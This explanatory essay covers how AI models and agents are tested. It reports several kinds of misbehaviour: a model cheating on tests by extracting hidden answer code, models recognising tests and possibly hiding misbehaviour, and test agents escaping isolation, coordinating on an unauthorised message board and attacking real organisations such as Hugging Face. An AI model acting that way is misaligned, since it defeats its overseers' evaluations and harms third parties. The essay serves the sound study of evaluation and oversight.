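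Nobody can write a complete specification of a good answer. Whether a refusal counts as a failure, for example, depends on what the user needed. Testers therefore ask people or another model to judge the answers, and these judges make mistakes. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000, and the judge flags 90 percent of the harmful answers but also 1 percent of the good ones. The measured failure rate will be about 1.1 percent, eleven times the true rate, and most of the flagged answers will be good.

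The operational profile is just as uncertain. Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. If four fifths of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model will fail on about 16 percent. If the proportions are reversed, it will fail on about 38 percent. Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that evaluating the risks of general-purpose models is intractable unless somebody first defines their operating conditions.

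A company with records of how people use its model can at least bound the profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for workflows that combine several agents. Suppose a log contains M requests, of which m are hard. The method in effect adds s imaginary requests, which could all be easy or all be hard, so the share of hard requests lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). Suppose also that s is 2 and the workflow fails on 1 percent of easy requests and 30 percent of hard ones. With one hard request in a log of eight, the overall failure rate is between 3.9 and 9.7 percent. With ten in a log of 98, the range narrows to 3.9 to 4.5 percent.

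A language model may also answer the same question differently when the wording or layout changes, whereas a calculator can ignore the spaces in "17 + 25". In an experiment that Zhao cites, changing the layout of a question without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older and fairly small model, by up to 76 percentage points. Suppose a model always answers a request correctly in the wording that 90 percent of people use, but is wrong half the time in the wording that the rest use. It will fail 5 percent of the time, but a tester who tries only the common wording will never see a failure.

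Many tests may provide little evidence if their results are related. If a tester collects 2,000 answers from 100 conversations, and the answers within each conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 100 independent results. With no failures, 2,000 independent answers would support a failure rate below 0.15 percent at 95 percent confidence, but 100 would support only a rate below 3 percent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each answer as an independent trial and uses the measured failure rate to predict the number of failures in long use. A rate of one in 1,000 implies about 100 failures in 100,000 answers whether or not the answers are independent, but confidence in the measured rate depends on whether they are.

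Statistical testing is practical for a modest claim about a narrow service. Zhao's example is a customer-support model that answers billing questions but cannot change accounts. The company might accept it only if tests show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations about billing disputes end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. About 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough, if they represent real use and are judged accurately.

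The result would then apply to one version of the service. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a supplier's update can change how a clinical research program behaves even if the program's own code stays the same.

### Giving an agent the same task five times

A single wrong step can make an agent fail its whole task. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and every step must succeed, an agent will complete about 60 percent of its 50-step tasks. This figure assumes that the steps are independent, which is unlikely because an early mistake may change what the agent sees and does later.

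In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents perform consistently. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, had 165 tasks that required web browsing and work with files. The second, from the τ-bench benchmark, simulated an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

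Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20 percent of the time, and changed details such as date formats. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was.

One of the study's twelve metrics is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 percent of the tasks and never completes the rest, while another completes each task on four out of five attempts. Both are 80 percent accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. The first is much easier to use safely, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

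Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was still low in the newest models. The agents handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to rewording, a combination that would be strange in ordinary software. The newest models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely than that of earlier models, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their own attempts had failed. They broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

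The researchers reported only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Their overall score deliberately separates reliability from accuracy, so an agent that consistently fails gets full marks for outcome consistency. The models did become more reliable in Littlewood's sense, which is about how often a system fails, because they completed more tasks. The small gains in the overall score are better read as evidence that the models' failures remained hard to predict.

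It is also far too small to support a claim about rare failures. Five attempts at each task make 130 runs, but they cover only 26 different tasks. Even if an agent never failed, the results would support only the claim that its failure rate on airline tasks of that kind is below about 11 percent.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and found eight assumptions that agents weaken. One is that testers are testing the same system that people will use. An agent with a memory can become a different system within a week without anyone updating it, and it may find tools or start other agents that were not there during the tests.

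### When the tests are too easy

Developers also need to know what a model is capable of, because some abilities would be dangerous even if the model used them unreliably. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, measures this by the length of the tasks that they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do the tasks, mostly in programming and cybersecurity, to establish how long each takes. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One curve of this kind is

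P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is how long the task takes a person and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50 percent time horizon.

The time horizon doesn't show which tasks a model will fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

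A 50 percent success rate is also far too low for a safety-critical system. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. If h is two hours and b is 1, the 99 percent horizon is about 73 seconds. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the estimate, since even a perfect agent would seem to fail them.

METR is running out of long tasks. The set METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that only five take 16 hours or more. By February, METR (2026) was calling the set "nearly saturated", and it now treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. With only five tasks that long, one more success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points, so METR can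 hardly distinguish a time horizon of 20 hours from one of 100.

Cheating made the problem worse when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, in June. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

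| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

None of these is clearly the right way to measure ability. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is correct if the model cheated because it couldn't do the task, but underestimates a model that could have done the task but found an easier way to score. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

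METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A clean test result could therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it has learned to hide its misbehaviour. To tell which, evaluators would need to know how the developer had trained the model and what had gone wrong inside the company.

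### Recognising a test

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such recognition rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of cases in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training.

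Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record from real use, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors.

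These scores depend on the choice of questions. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The models also tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini. Most importantly, a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, and even if it does, it may not behave differently.

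Researchers have found mixed evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals to suppress its recognition of tests. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 percentage point between two settings. It also cites a study that found little effect on models' behaviour when they said they recognised a test.

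Recognising a test does not usually change a model's behaviour much, but it can. Even a small effect could matter a lot in a search for rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one real task out of 100, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, testers will measure a rate of one in 1,000. Running more tests will make them more confident in this figure, which is a tenth of the real rate.

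Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. Testers can reduce both problems by making tests more like real use, but they can't easily show that they have succeeded. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

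### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic turned out to have attacked real organisations. OpenAI's August technical report covers an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation.

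METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation calculated its scores, rather than to steal the answers.

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three organisations during evaluations it had configured wrongly. The evaluations dated back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

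A test of a dangerous ability has to be safe even if the model turns out to have the ability. Engineers testing whether an agent can break into computers can't justify the test's isolation by assuming that the agent can't. They need other evidence that the isolation works, such as attacks on it by independent experts and a monitor outside the test environment that would notice unexpected traffic. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

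Formal proof could help with part of this. A theorem like the one about xv6 can show that a sandbox limits what a program may do, however clever the program is. But it would not have prevented Anthropic's mistake if the configuration permitted the connection, because the sandbox would have been enforcing the wrong rules.

The incidents also undermine some of the evidence the evaluations were meant to produce. Results from 1,200 agents that share messages are not independent. The agents that attacked real targets may have taken them for part of an exercise, so it is also hard to know what they would do in ordinary use. Richard and colleagues see the July failures as symptoms of testing practices that are still largely improvised.

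### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model by studying its internal workings, which might reveal things that don't show in its answers. Heidari and colleagues looked inside six models for signs that they recognise when they are being tested. The models' parameters (their internal numbers) are public, and each model has between 7 and 49 billion of them.

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one version told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations at the end of the two versions of pair i, the average difference is

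v = (1/16) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ).

The difference between the average activations on real-user prompts and on evaluator prompts defines a direction from "test" towards "real use". The researchers could then score any new prompt by how far its activations lie in that direction. As a simplified example with two activations, suppose the real-user prompts average (3, 1) and the evaluator prompts average (1, 1). The averages differ only in the first number, so a prompt with activations (2.5, 7) scores 2.5, which is closer to the real-user average of 3 than to the evaluator average of 1.

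The researchers tried this on 100 real conversations and 100 questions from a test of honesty. In every model, at least one layer separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.7, though the score at some other layers was worse than guessing. The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another model judged 3,000 answers from each and found no sign that the model recognized a test in at least 93.9 percent of them. The internal score correlated only weakly, below 0.19, with whether an answer mentioned a test.

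Adding the direction to a model's activations while it was writing could still change what it said. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "test", the models more often talked about being tested. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by 0.2 to 1.5, depending on the model. In two of the models, the difference was already present before their developers trained them to follow instructions.

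This is good evidence that a model can distinguish tests from real use without saying so. But the direction may represent only a difference in style, since real users write casually and benchmark questions tend to be polished and self-contained. The researchers found that random directions did not work as well, which does not rule out style. They also measured only whether the models mentioned tests, and not whether the models behaved worse when they detected no test.

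The result resembles Jonas and Kording's finding that some transistors tracked the brightness of a dot on the screen without setting it. Researchers can measure an internal signal and may still not know how the system uses it. It helps to try the methods on a system where the answer is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with a model trained to mark the occasions when it recognises a test, without saying so, which lets researchers check whether a method finds those occasions. A method that passes may still fail on a model that learned to recognise tests by itself.

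Interpretability therefore gives designers only a little of the understanding they have of ordinary software. Researchers can sometimes use it to answer a specific question about a model, much as Thompson and Layzell answered one about their circuit, and it may reveal problems that testing would miss. It can't yet show that a large model contains no dangerous behaviour. Outsiders usually can't try to show this, because the biggest developers don't publish their models' internal numbers.

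### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. Safety cases come from nuclear power and aviation, and the proposal would apply them to AI at an earlier stage than usual. The July incidents are a good argument for this, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them to anyone.

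A safety case for a reactor's protection system describes a particular machine with a particular job, whereas a model in training has no fixed job and will change as training continues. Khlaaf's objection about undefined uses therefore applies even more strongly to such a model. She also warned against treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intend, which some AI researchers call "alignment". The software at Warsaw, for example, met its specification and still contributed to the accident.

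Richard and colleagues think the weakest part of a safety case for agents is the step from the evidence to the claims, because agents may behave differently in use than in tests. A developer could therefore complete every required test and still have little reason to believe the safety case's conclusion. They studied military systems such as Agent Network, which the US Department of War announced in June with a promise of rigorous testing, but the criticism applies equally to a training run.

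These objections are much stronger against a claim that a model is safe in general than against a narrower one. A developer might claim that agents in a particular training run can't reach outside computers, or that a monitor will stop them before they do serious damage. Engineers can test such claims by attacking the barriers and hiding simulated misbehaviour for the monitor to find. Richard and colleagues recommend limiting claims to defined missions and enforceable rules, measuring how much behaviour varies between runs, and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They also want developers to state when evidence expires. In a training run, it could expire when the model gets much better at hacking.

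A developer can also argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR relied partly on this kind of argument for GPT-5.6 Sol. This argument is simpler than showing that a capable model will behave well, but it gets weaker as training makes models more capable. METR's tasks can also no longer measure the strongest models accurately.

It also matters who checks the case. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR does not accept payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models.

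By November 2026, METR was proposing that developers share much more of their internal evidence. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* calls for assessing whether agents inside a company could do serious harm undetected, whether training might be hiding signs of worse behaviour, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. METR had tried out such assessments from February to March and again from August to October. Such evidence is closer to what a safety case needs than another benchmark score, because it would let outsiders examine how the company trains and monitors its models. But METR is relying on cooperation, and developers can refuse to share the evidence.
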